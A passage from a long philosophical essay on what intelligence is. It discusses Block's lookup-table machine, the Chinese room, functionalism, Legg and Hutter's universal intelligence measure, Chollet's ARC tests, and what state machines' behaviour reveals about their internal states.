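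A billion people with one entry each, however, can cover only a billion combinations of state and input, or about 30 bits, whereas keeping track of an hour's conversation took about 5,000. A crowd big enough to converse by this method would be as impossible as Block's lookup table, and it would work in a similar way, since each man waits for one exact situation and gives a fixed response. This resemblance may explain some of our reluctance to call the crowd intelligent. In a note, Block mentions another version, in which each little man imitates one of your nerve cells, and says that intuition fails in that case. That system would keep the organisation of your brain, so a functionalist has a much better case for calling it intelligent.

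Some functionalists have given a worse argument that someone with little men in his head could be intelligent. According to Block, they say they would still call a valued colleague intelligent if he turned out to have little men in his head, because internal differences that don't affect behaviour are irrelevant. The lookup-table machine is a counterexample to that principle. They could reach the same verdict by saying that the colleague has the right kind of internal organisation.

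### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is an objection to the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese questions. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as fluent answers. Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The rulebook could describe any program, including one with the same organisation as a Chinese speaker's mind, so the argument applies to deep functionalism as well as shallow.

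According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system that answers the questions, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes he makes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the questions meant.

Defenders of the systems reply think this assumes that if the man doesn't understand something, no process inside him can understand it either. He says no when we ask him in English whether he knows Chinese, but the answer is yes when we ask in Chinese. The answers in the two languages may also disagree about where the speaker grew up and what he likes to eat. The Chinese answers don't prove that anything understands them, since a lookup table could produce them too. But the man's honest report in English doesn't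 prove the opposite, because he has no access to the information the rules are used to track. To settle the matter, we would need to know what kind of program the rulebook describes.

Even if Searle is right, his conclusion is about meaning, and Block thinks meaning and intelligence are separable. He imagines particles in a swamp coming together by chance to form an exact copy of your brain. If someone connected it to suitable inputs and outputs and gave it a sum, it would respond intelligently. But it couldn't think about the Pantheon, because no information from the Pantheon has ever reached it. Block concludes that what a thought is about depends partly on the past, while intelligence depends on what a system has the capacity to do. He says his account is mentalistic, despite its resemblance to behaviourism, because the capacities he means are capacities to solve problems, work things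 out and decide.

### Too strict or too lax

Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them, and liberal if it attributes minds to things that don't. He argues that functionalism can't avoid one fault without having the other.

If functionalists take the roles of mental states from a detailed scientific psychology of human beings, including unconscious processes, Block's Martians have no beliefs, because they don't think as we do. Perhaps they store a great deal and calculate little, while we do the opposite. If functionalists instead take the roles from common sense, the Martians qualify as having beliefs, but so does any system of little men arranged to fill those roles. If they also stop specifying what the inputs and outputs are, almost anything might qualify. Block imagines a rich sheikh who manipulates the economy of Bolivia until its credits, debits and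 growth rates are related to one another just as the sheikh's own inputs, outputs and mental states are. Block is certain that the economy of Bolivia has no mental states.

| What has to match a human being | Lookup-table machine | Little men, one per table entry | Martians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Included | Included | Included |
| Common-sense roles of mental states | Excluded, if arbitrary groupings don't count as states | Included, according to Block | Included |
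| Detailed human psychology | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Block considers the possibility that psychologists might study thinking creatures from many planets and discover laws that cover all of them, much as biologists found laws of heredity that cover peas and people. He admits that such laws would solve his problem, but nobody knows whether psychologists could find them. He presents the dilemma as a challenge to functionalists, not as a refutation.

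The challenge is less severe for intelligence than for the mind as a whole, because an account of intelligence doesn't have to give the complete role of every belief. It could set a minimum that Martians and humans meet in different ways. But the Martians do show why the minimum is hard to state. Designers can often reduce calculation by using more memory, and the lookup table is the extreme case. A chess player who has memorized her openings and works out the rest is somewhere in between.

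### How alike the insides must be

In 1984 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and have the same functional architecture. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and the functional architecture is the set of basic operations from which a system builds its procedures.

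David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. At the computational level, we describe the function it computes; at the algorithmic level, the procedure it uses; and at the implementational level, the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they match only at the computational level.

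Block describes machines that multiply in different ways. One works directly in decimal numbers, while another converts them to binary, multiplies them, and converts the answer back. The two are weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but they use different algorithms. Two binary multipliers might share an algorithm and differ only in whether they use valves or transistors.

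The comparison of procedures has to stop at a system's simplest parts. A psychologist or computer scientist can explain multiplication in terms of addition, and addition in terms of gates, but how a gate works is a question for electronics, or for another field if the gate isn't electronic. Two gates with the same inputs and outputs therefore count as computationally the same, whatever is inside them. Block says that behaviourism is true of these simplest parts, but of no other computational devices.

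Neither of Pylyshyn's standards is right for intelligence, because weak equivalence to a person would include the lookup-table machine and strong equivalence would exclude the Martians. Strong equivalence might even exclude some humans, since two people can solve the same problem by different steps.

### Trying, failing and revising

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose a standard between the two. They argue that intelligence consists in a process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. A solver tries something, meets resistance from the material or from other people, rethinks the problem if necessary, and tries again. They identify seven features of this cycle and suggest tests for them. They rename Pylyshyn's strong equivalence "hard" equivalence, and call two systems "strongly"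 equivalent to the extent that they share the seven features.

| Feature | What the solver does | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Makes many attempts and changes them when they fail | Introduce new information partway through |
| Extension over time | Returns to a problem and builds on earlier attempts | Set the same or a related problem in a later session |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Notices a badly specified problem and holds off answering | Set a problem that has too little information for one answer |
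| Feedback with the medium | Lets the proof, canvas or data change the course of the work | Introduce new information partway through |
| Value-laden framing | Judges which problems and moves are worthwhile | Set a badly specified problem, or dispute the answer |
| Accountability to others | Reasons with people who object | Dispute the answer partway through |
| Formation | Changes through practice, and so approaches later problems differently | Set the same or a related problem in a later session |

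The cycle doesn't require a brain. Richardson and colleagues find it in honeybee swarms, whose scouts advertise possible nest sites and signal to one another to stop advertising rival ones. They also find it in a slime mould, a single cell that avoids places where it has already left slime. They think current AI systems have some of the features and only appear to have others. They regard Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, as at most weakly equivalent to a person.

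The proposal would admit the Martians, as long as they try things and learn from failure. But it fits some kinds of intelligence better than others. A good mathematician may see the answer to a problem at once, without failing first or arguing with anyone. Richardson and colleagues could point to the years of practice that made this possible, but that reply doesn't cover the swamp brain, which has never practised anything and would still do the sum. Intelligence seems more likely to require the ability to notice and correct mistakes than a history of making them, and Ryle said much the same about skill.

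### Whether the seven features are internal

Richardson and colleagues call their standard a matter of process, but they also say that each feature can be observed in a solver's behaviour. If the features were only patterns in behaviour, the proposal would be a demanding form of behaviourism, and a large enough lookup-table machine would have all seven. Its programmers could store false starts, hesitations, thoughtful replies to objections and a better approach for a later session. The suggested tests wouldn't expose it, because the table would have an entry for every new piece of information or objection.

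They would presumably reject that result, because they distinguish systems that carry out a feature from systems that only display it. For example, a language model may write out reasoning steps that had little to do with how it reached its answer. The table machine's false starts are a clear case of display, because deleting one would leave the stored solution that follows it unchanged. A mathematician, however, might not have found her proof without her failed attempt. The difference is whether the failure helped to cause the success, which is a fact about how one internal state leads to another. Understood this way, the proposal is a kind of functionalism that describes roles more coarsely than an algorithm does, and behaviour is the evidence that a system's states play those roles.

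One of the suggested tests already involves more than watching what the solver does. In the later session, the tester removes the solver's record of the earlier one and checks whether the solver still retains what it learned. The tester therefore has to know which parts of the system are the solver and which are its notes. That is easy with a student and a notebook, but with an unfamiliar machine, the tester has to find out how the machine works.

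The other tests don't require that knowledge, and they are still good evidence about real systems, which can't store a revision for every possible interruption or objection.

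## Definitions by range of success and by routes through a problem

Block meant his lookup-table machine as a counterexample to a definition that pairs each input with a response. Behaviour can also be described more abstractly, by how many kinds of problem a system solves or by how it gets from a problem to a solution. Several psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have defined intelligence in these ways. Most of their definitions are still behavioural, so they may still be open to counterexamples like Block's despite being more abstract.

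### A stock of skills

The American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys defined intelligence as the entire repertoire of intellectual skills and knowledge that a person has acquired and can use at a given time. He let agreement among psychologists determine which skills count as intellectual. On this view, an intelligence test samples the repertoire, much as an examiner might ask a pianist to play three of the forty pieces she knows.

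Having skills is different from being able to learn new ones. Suppose two pupils know exactly the same French today, but one learnt it in a year and the other in five. Most teachers would call the faster pupil brighter. *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, a short essay on AI, points out that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An expert with anterograde amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories, may remain highly skilled but learn nothing more.

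In a 1968 passage that Robert Epstein quotes in the *Encyclopedia of Human Intelligence* (1994), B. F. Skinner wrote that people differ in how fast they learn and forget, and therefore in the size of the repertoire they can acquire and keep. He presumed that intelligence tests mainly measure these differences. If so, a large repertoire is a sign of intelligence rather than intelligence itself, and not always a reliable sign, because a fast learner who never went to school may know less than a slow one with good teachers.

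Humphreys could reply that the two pupils' repertoires do differ, because he counted habits of learning and of applying a method to new material as part of the repertoire. But this reply makes those habits much more important than the rest of the repertoire, and a definition that simply counts everything a person can do gives them no special place.

### A fixed end and varying means

In 1890 the psychologist William James proposed that the mark of mind is pursuing a fixed end and changing the path to suit the circumstances. This mark doesn't depend on any particular skill. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. An air bubble rising into an upturned jar of water stays trapped at the top, whereas a frog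 in need of air will swim back down and out under the rim. The filings and the bubble follow a fixed path and arrive only by accident.

This helps with the many different movements of posting a letter, since what they have in common is where they lead.

Newell and Simon defined the idea of a path precisely in their work on human problem solving. They described a problem as a space of positions, with a starting position, a goal and a set of permitted moves between positions. Someone solves the problem by finding a path, which is a sequence of moves from the start to the goal.

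In the river puzzle, the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage can each be on either bank, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 positions. Six of these leave the goat with the wolf or the cabbage while the farmer is on the other side, so ten are safe. There are two shortest solutions, each of seven crossings, because he can take either the wolf or the cabbage over after the goat. He cannot get everything across without undoing some of his progress, and in both solutions he does this by bringing the goat back partway through.

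### A blocked corridor

A small grid shows how finding a route differs from following one. Suppose nine rooms form a three-by-three square, and corridors join each room to those directly beside, above and below it.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I |

Two robots start in A every morning and deliver the post to I. One has memorised a single route of right, right, down, down. The other keeps a map and works out a shortest route each time, going right before down when it has a choice. Both go through A, B, C, F and I, so a clerk who watched them for a year would record the same route for both every day.

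One morning someone blocks the corridor between C and F. The first robot reaches C, turns down and pushes against the barrier. The second removes the corridor from its map and counts steps outwards from C. It can reach B in one step; A and E in two; D, F and H in three; and G and I in four. It then traces back from I to find the route C, B, E, F, I, and delivers the post late.

Behaviour includes what each robot would have done in a changed building, so the robots' behaviour had differed all along. The clerk saw no difference because nobody changed the building while the clerk was watching. Someone who defines intelligence as finding routes can therefore still be a behaviourist, and can test for it by blocking corridors, as psychologists have done with rats.

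But a table could reproduce the second robot's behavior. The building has 12 corridors, each open or blocked, which makes 2^12 = 4,096 layouts. The robot can be in any of 9 rooms and aim for any of the other 8, so a table with 4,096 × 9 × 8 = 294,912 entries could hold the best next move for every case. That would fit easily on a cheap memory chip. A ten-by-ten grid of rooms has 180 corridors and about 1.5 × 10^54 layouts, too many for anyone to build such a table.

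The path view therefore faces much the same objection as the definition Block attacked. If a system finds good detours in a large building, that is strong evidence that it isn't using a lookup table. But if intelligence is the capacity to find routes, a lookup table for a hundred rooms would also be intelligent, even though such a table is impossible to build.

### Spaces of genes and bodies

The positions in Newell and Simon's account need not be physical places, and biologists have applied the idea to systems without brains. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition in Diverse Embodiments* (Fields and Levin, 2022) defines intelligence as competence in navigating a space, meaning any collection of states with some notion of distance between them. The possible shapes of an animal's body form one such space, and its possible patterns of gene activity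 form another.

A tadpole's eyes and jaws have to move as it becomes a frog. When researchers made tadpoles with scrambled faces, most still grew into largely normal frogs, which shows that the organs don't just move a set distance in a set direction. They took new paths, and some went too far and came back. Newts provide a similar case. Several cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule. If researchers make the cells larger, fewer of them take part, and if the cells are very large, a single one bends round on itself to make a tubule of the same width.

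The most surprising case involves flatworms placed in a solution of barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium across cell membranes. Their heads degenerate, but the remaining tails grow new heads that tolerate barium. Only a handful of genes differ in activity between the old heads and the new. Flatworms don't meet barium in the wild, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific response to it, and their cells don't multiply fast enough to try changes at random until one works. Nobody knows how the cells find the right genes. Fields and Levin suggest that they might treat the damage as an instance of a more familiar problem that flatworms can already solve.

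### The ant, the landslide and the ball

Simon himself warned against reading too much into a path. In a 1969 book, he described an ant making its way home across a beach. Its track winds so much that it looks like the work of a complicated mind, but the ant may only be heading for its nest and turning aside at each obstacle. In that case, the track's complexity comes from the beach. Simon thought that much of the complexity of people's behaviour might also come from their environment.

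We therefore learn little from the number of bends in an ant's path, and more from seeing whether the ant still gets home after we rearrange the pebbles or move the nest.

Someone also has to choose the space, which is another difficulty. Fields and Levin accept this. They treat a claim about what a system is navigating, and towards what goal, as a hypothesis to judge by how well it helps us predict and control the system. They add that an estimate of another system's intelligence is also an IQ test for the observer. But if the observer can choose the space and goal freely enough, anything can count as navigating well, including a landslide whose goal is defined as the place where it stops.

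The remedy is to choose the space and the goal before disturbing the system. With the tadpoles, anyone who took a normal frog's face to be the goal would have predicted that displaced organs would take new routes, while anyone who thought organs move set distances would have predicted scrambled frogs. We couldn't have made such a prediction about the landslide, because we only learn its "goal" by seeing where it ends up.

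A ball in a smooth bowl is harder to exclude, because we can say in advance that it will reach the bottom from any starting point. Following James's example of the filings, we can put an obstacle in its way. If the ball has to go up before it can go further down, it settles in the first hollow it meets. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), which sets out a related framework, gives the example of a dog that can reach its goal on the far side of a fence only by first moving away from it. The paper proposes estimating a system's intelligence by how well it avoids getting stuck at a point that is merely better than its surroundings, and by that standard the ball has almost none.

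Water poured into a hollow rises until it spills over the lowest edge and continues downhill, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent for that. In an experiment James reports, a headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and often uses its left foot if the right one has been amputated. Some physiologists attributed purpose to the spinal cord, but James didn't commit himself to their conclusion.

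Fields and Levin can accept these cases as very low degrees of competence, since they think intelligence comes in degrees and apply their mathematical framework to every physical system that lasts long enough for someone to identify it. Anyone who finds that too generous needs a further requirement, and range is a natural one, because a mind can pursue many different ends while the water and the headless frog each do one thing.

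### Adding up success in every environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned range of success into a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

*Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π).*

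| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards |
| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
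| Υ(π) | The agent's intelligence |

The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that preferred such formulas would do badly in most simple environments.

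To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there were only three environments, each described by an unrealistically short program. One rewards always pressing the left button, another rewards alternating between left and right, and the third is chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0 |
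| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.1625, and the chess program scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter similarly rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that records which action has produced the best rewards after each observation and usually repeats it.

The formula also gives a higher score to agents that plan. In another of their examples, an agent stands at the foot of a playground slide. If it rests in the first round, it earns 1/32. If it climbs, it earns nothing in the first round but 1/4 in the second, when it slides down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, much as the ball stays in its hollow.

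A thinker and a lookup table that always act alike get the same score, because in this formula they are the same agent. The symbol π stands for a rule that links histories to actions, and it does not specify how a system carries out the rule. A finite table would eventually run out of entries, but the total reward in each environment is limited, so less and less of it remains to be won over time. A long enough table can therefore score arbitrarily close to the thinker.

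Legg and Hutter accept this result. They call their approach "unabashedly functional", meaning that they care how well a system works, not that they are functionalists in the philosophers' sense. If a gigantic table solved a huge range of problems, they would call it intelligent. They also refuse to make efficiency part of the definition. They argue that if a rat had human abilities to learn and solve problems, we wouldn't think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

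The rat is a good reason not to treat Choi's density as a scale of intelligence, but it helps less with Block's machine, because Block objects to how the machine finds its replies, not to its size. Legg and Hutter have a different purpose from Block's, since they want a standard for building powerful machines. An engineer who needs a problem solved may not care whether the solver thinks, but it doesn't follow that a table which solves the problem thinks or reasons.

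The measure also has a technical weakness, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. Suppose a new machine has chess built in, so that describing chess takes only two bits, while the two button games now take five and six bits. The chess program then scores 0.25 and the learner scores 0.9/32 + 0.8/64, or about 0.04, so their ranking is reversed.

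Legg and Hutter acknowledge that switching reference machines can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial" and cites a 2015 paper in which Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. So the measure does not remove the choice that Fields and Levin leave to observers, because someone still has to decide which environments count as simple.

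Agents in this framework exchange symbols with an environment, and their bodies make no difference. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) object that such definitions include little about the body and its surroundings. They hold that biological intelligence consists in controlling one's interaction with an uncertain environment by predicting it accurately, and that the body determines much of what there is to predict.

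### What a skill cost to acquire

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, fast learners score higher because an agent loses reward while it is still learning. An agent that starts out knowing the answers loses nothing and gets full credit. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that giving such credit is a mistake. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, designers can give a system as much skill as they like, and its performance then reveals little about its own ability to cope with anything new.

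François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account how much a system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how varied and unfamiliar the tasks were. Suppose two programs each win nine games in ten at a new card game, one after practising on twenty games and the other after ten million. Other things being equal, the one that needed only twenty is more intelligent. If its designers had built in a winning strategy, however, its success would not count toward its intelligence.

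This explains why chess impresses us more in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learnt it using a general ability, and could have used that ability to learn many other things. We can't infer that about a chess program. Chollet says that people who expect the program to be intelligent confuse a process with its product, since the intelligence was that of the researchers who wrote it. Block similarly attributed the intelligence his machine appeared to show to its programmers.

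On Chollet's definition, two systems with the same capacities can differ in intelligence because they started with different knowledge or needed different amounts of practice. Block's machine would do very badly by this measure. A judge could teach it a card game during the conversation, and it would seem to learn, but its stored replies already covered the whole lesson before the judge arrived. The version that came about by accident would do just as badly, because its replies were also there from the start. The definition is therefore not behaviourism about intelligence, but it isn't quite psychologism either, because it depends on a system's starting knowledge and history as well as on what goes on inside it now.

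*PotARCin* (2026), a study of tests based on Chollet's definition, uses "skill acquisition" for working out a rule from a few examples within a single task, not for learning that lasts for months. In this sense of the term, amnesia need not count against the definition. Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could hold a puzzle in mind for long enough to solve it, and he still scored above average on intelligence tests. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker raises a more general doubt, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questioning whether everything we call intelligence reduces to it. Good judgement about a familiar matter, for example, seems intelligent even if the person acquired it slowly.

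### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that loose squares drop to the bottom. The puzzles are meant to require only the kind of knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, so that people and machines start on roughly equal terms.

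AI systems did poorly on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, for several years, but by September 2026, according to *PotARCin*, they had come close to the maximum score. It now has two successors. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 tried to defeat systems that had relied on enormous amounts of computing to succeed on the first version. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That result is a year old, and the contest limited entrants' computing, so it doesn't show what the strongest models can do now.

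A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't by itself measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by what they cost to run. Chollet's definition also requires an estimate of what each system had learnt beforehand, which is hard to make for a model trained on a large part of everything people have written.

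*PotARCin* asks whether a system that produces the right grid has acquired a rule it can reuse on closely related problems. Ryle used a similar test when he judged a marksman by his later shots. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points to the risk that the puzzles measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than intelligence in general. This is more a problem for the puzzles than for Chollet's definition of intelligence, because someone could accept the definition and test for intelligence with languages, tools or card games instead.

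### Keeping intelligence distinct from cognition

Coelho Mollo's proposal does without a formula. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
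- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in the light of past experience.

The robot with the map is flexible and goal-directed, and it adapts a little by remembering the barrier. But it isn't general, because it can only deliver post.

Coelho Mollo wants an account that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers can share, so he avoids favouring any species, origin or kind of mechanism. He also thinks the word "intelligence" should tell us more about a system than "cognition" already does. Cognition, as he uses the term, covers most of the internal processes that help guide behaviour, including perception, memory and rigid habits. On some theories it extends to bacteria and plants. Calling all these systems slightly intelligent would add almost nothing to the claim that they are cognitive. He therefore prefers a threshold, though a vague one. Bacteria and plants could still pass it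 if they showed all four features often enough.

Regenerating flatworms would have to meet the same standard. Their response to barium is flexible, but one remarkable solution doesn't show that their cells behave appropriately across many kinds of task. Rationality differs from intelligence because it involves meeting some standard of good or optimal choice. Deep Blue chooses its chess moves rationally in this sense without being intelligent.

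This is a good argument for a threshold but a weaker one for defining intelligence by behaviour, because we could also distinguish intelligence from cognition by treating it as a special kind of cognition. The stronger reason for a behavioural account is that it is neutral about mechanisms. But Block is neutral about most mechanisms too, as his Martian example shows, and Coelho Mollo allows that evidence might one day show that intelligence requires a particular internal organisation.

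He isn't troubled by Block's machine, because he offers the four features as symptoms of intelligence and not as a definition. Symptoms can mislead in contrived cases, and the laws of nature rule out Block's machine. For people with complete paralysis, he would rely on other evidence, such as whether they belong to a kind of creature that usually behaves intelligently. These replies are reasonable, but they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence and leave open what intelligence consists in.

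The four features also depend on judgements about what is appropriate and which goals a system has. Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, argues that we can't explain purposeful and flexible behaviour without describing how the agent represents its goal and its surroundings. A man who leans against a wall and accidentally presses a light switch has not acted intelligently, but the same movement could be intelligent if he made it to frighten off a thief. Oedipus wanted to marry the queen of Thebes but did not want to marry his mother, and they were the same woman. To tell whether he achieved his goal, we have to know how he thought of her as well as whom he married. Such descriptions may only pick out a pattern in what an agent does and would have done in other circumstances, for instance if a messenger had told Oedipus earlier who the queen was. Zipoli Caiani doesn't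 claim that they must correspond to real representations inside the agent.

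## What sequences of actions prove about internal states

A complete record of a system's behaviour would list its response to every possible series of inputs. The record wouldn't describe gears, nerve cells or beliefs, but we could still use it to rule out some possibilities for what is inside. For example, if a machine's response to its second coin depends on what the first one was, the machine must keep some trace of the first coin. Mathematicians and engineers have worked out how much can be inferred from such a record.

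### Systems as sets of possible sequences

For most of the twentieth century, control theorists, who study how to steer machines and physical processes, began by dividing a system's variables into inputs and outputs. The mathematician Jan Willems thought physics often gives no reason for that division. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, he identifies a system with the set of trajectories it allows, which he calls its behaviour. A trajectory is a complete history of the quantities that interest us, and the set includes trajectories that could happen but never do.

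The law for a 300-ohm resistor allows every history in which the voltage is always 300 times the current and rules out all others. Willems calls such a description an "exclusion law". It doesn't specify whether the voltage drives the current or the reverse.

Engineers often need extra variables to work out a system's behaviour, and Willems calls these latent variables. Suppose the resistor is really a sealed box in which a 100-ohm and a 200-ohm resistor sit one after the other. An engineer would write an equation for the voltage across each and add them:

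*total voltage = 100 × current + 200 × current = 300 × current.*

The two separate voltages are latent variables, and they disappear from the result. A box with two 150-ohm resistors would have the same behaviour. Willems gives a general theorem that we can always describe a system's behaviour without its latent variables if the system obeys linear differential equations with constant coefficients.

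*Paradigms and Puzzles in Modelling Dynamical Systems* (Willems, 1987) gives intelligence as an example of a latent variable, because psychologists use it to explain test scores. Another example is price, which economists use to relate supply to demand. Calling intelligence a latent variable leaves open whether it corresponds to something inside a person, as the separate voltages correspond to something inside the box, or only makes the equations simpler.

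A system's state is a special kind of latent variable. *State Construction and Subspace Identification*, a set of slides on Willems's approach, describes the state as containing everything about the past that matters for the future, so it amounts to the system's memory. A drinks machine needs some memory, but an ideal resistor has none, because its current a minute ago doesn't limit its current now.

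### Deriving states from histories

We can work out what a system has to remember without opening it. The method comes from work by John Myhill and Anil Nerode in the late 1950s, and it uses a single rule:

*Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation has the same result after both.*

Block's drinks machine charges ten cents and accepts nickels and dimes. Suppose we have never seen its table of states and know only what comes out after each series of coins.

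| Coins so far | Result of a nickel | Result of a dime |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Coke |
| Nickel | Coke | Coke and a nickel |
| Dime | Nothing | Coke |
| Nickel, nickel | Nothing | Coke |
| Nickel, dime | Nothing | Coke |
| Dime, nickel | Coke | Coke and a nickel |
| Dime, dime | Nothing | Coke |

The histories form two groups, those after which a nickel produces nothing and those after which it produces a Coke. We still have to check longer continuations. Adding a nickel to a history in the "nothing" group gives a history in the "Coke" group, while adding a dime gives another in the "nothing" group. Adding either coin to a history in the "Coke" group gives one in the "nothing" group. So if we add the same coins to two histories in the same group, they stay in the same group as each other, and the machine's outputs match at every step. The two groups are the states S1 and S2 in Block's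 table, and we have found them from behaviour alone.

Judging a system only by whether its next step is valid can be very misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of the game Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if the column has room. If each column can hold up to 1,000 discs, a program that names columns at random, without keeping any information about the board, will be right in more than 99 per cent of positions. A column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the proportion of positions with no full column is (1,000/1,001)^7, or about 0.993.

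Under Myhill and Nerode's rule, two states are different if some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. Suppose players drop discs into columns, and the third column has room for three more discs in one position and ten in another. The same next moves may be legal in both positions, but dropping four more discs into the third column is legal only in the second, so they are different states.

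### States that make no difference

Suppose the manufacturer fits the drinks machine with a small wheel that flips between white and black whenever the machine sells a Coke. The wheel can be either colour whether or not the customer has five cents of credit, so the machine has four states.

| State | Nickel | Dime |
|---|---|---|
| No credit, white | Nothing; go to five cents, white | Coke; go to no credit, black |
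| Five cents, white | Coke; go to no credit, black | Coke and a nickel; go to no credit, black |
| No credit, black | Nothing; go to five cents, black | Coke; go to no credit, white |
| Five cents, black | Coke; go to no credit, white | Coke and a nickel; go to no credit, white |

The colour never affects what comes out, so no series of coins could reveal that the wheel exists, though anyone who opened the case would see it.

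In *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022), Davide Sangiorgi traces a method for removing surplus states to work that David Huffman and Edward Moore published in the 1950s. We first group states that give the same output for each coin, which here puts the two no-credit states in one group and the two five-cent states in another. Then we split any group whose members go to different groups after the same coin. Neither group needs splitting, so the four-state table shrinks to Block's two-state table.

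Behaviour therefore determines the smallest set of states that could produce it, but not the states that a machine actually has. A deterministic machine that behaves like Block's needs at least two states. If it were in the same state after one nickel as before any coins, it would respond to a second nickel as it did to the first, and it doesn't. But it could have four states, or a separate state for every series of coins, like the version that stores its output for each series.

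This result lets behaviourists define states without looking inside a system. They can say that two people are in the same state of mind if both would respond in the same way to everything from now on, whatever their pasts. But states defined this way can't distinguish a thinker from a lookup-table machine that gives the same replies, because the definition would sort the histories of both into the same groups.

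### What an experimenter can find out

An experimenter never has a complete record of a machine's behavior. A drinks machine that has behaved normally for 999 coins might give away a free Coke after the thousandth. Repeated trials can rule that out only if the experimenter already knows something about the machine's internal states, such as a limit on their number.

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, found a different limit. Even an experimenter who has the machine's full table may be unable to find out which state it started in. His example has four states, but three are enough to show this. A box with two buttons and a lamp can serve as an example.

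| Starting state | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lamp flashes; go to A | No flash; go to A |
| B | No flash; go to A | No flash; go to A |
| C | Lamp flashes; go to A | Lamp flashes; go to A |

Any two of these states respond differently to at least one button. The left button separates A from B, and the right button separates A from C. But suppose the box starts in A. If we press the left button, the lamp flashes, so the box must have started in A or C. It is now in A either way, so we can't find out which it was by pressing more buttons. If we press the right button instead, we can never find out whether it started in A or B. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares Moore's theorem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since finding out one thing prevents us from finding out another.

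Psychologists face a similar problem. Once someone has tried a puzzle without a hint, nobody can find out how she would have done with a hint on her first try. An experimenter with two boxes in the same state could press a different button on each, but there are no exact copies of people. So two internal states can differ in what the system would do even when no experiment on that system could tell them apart.

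### Machines that work by chance

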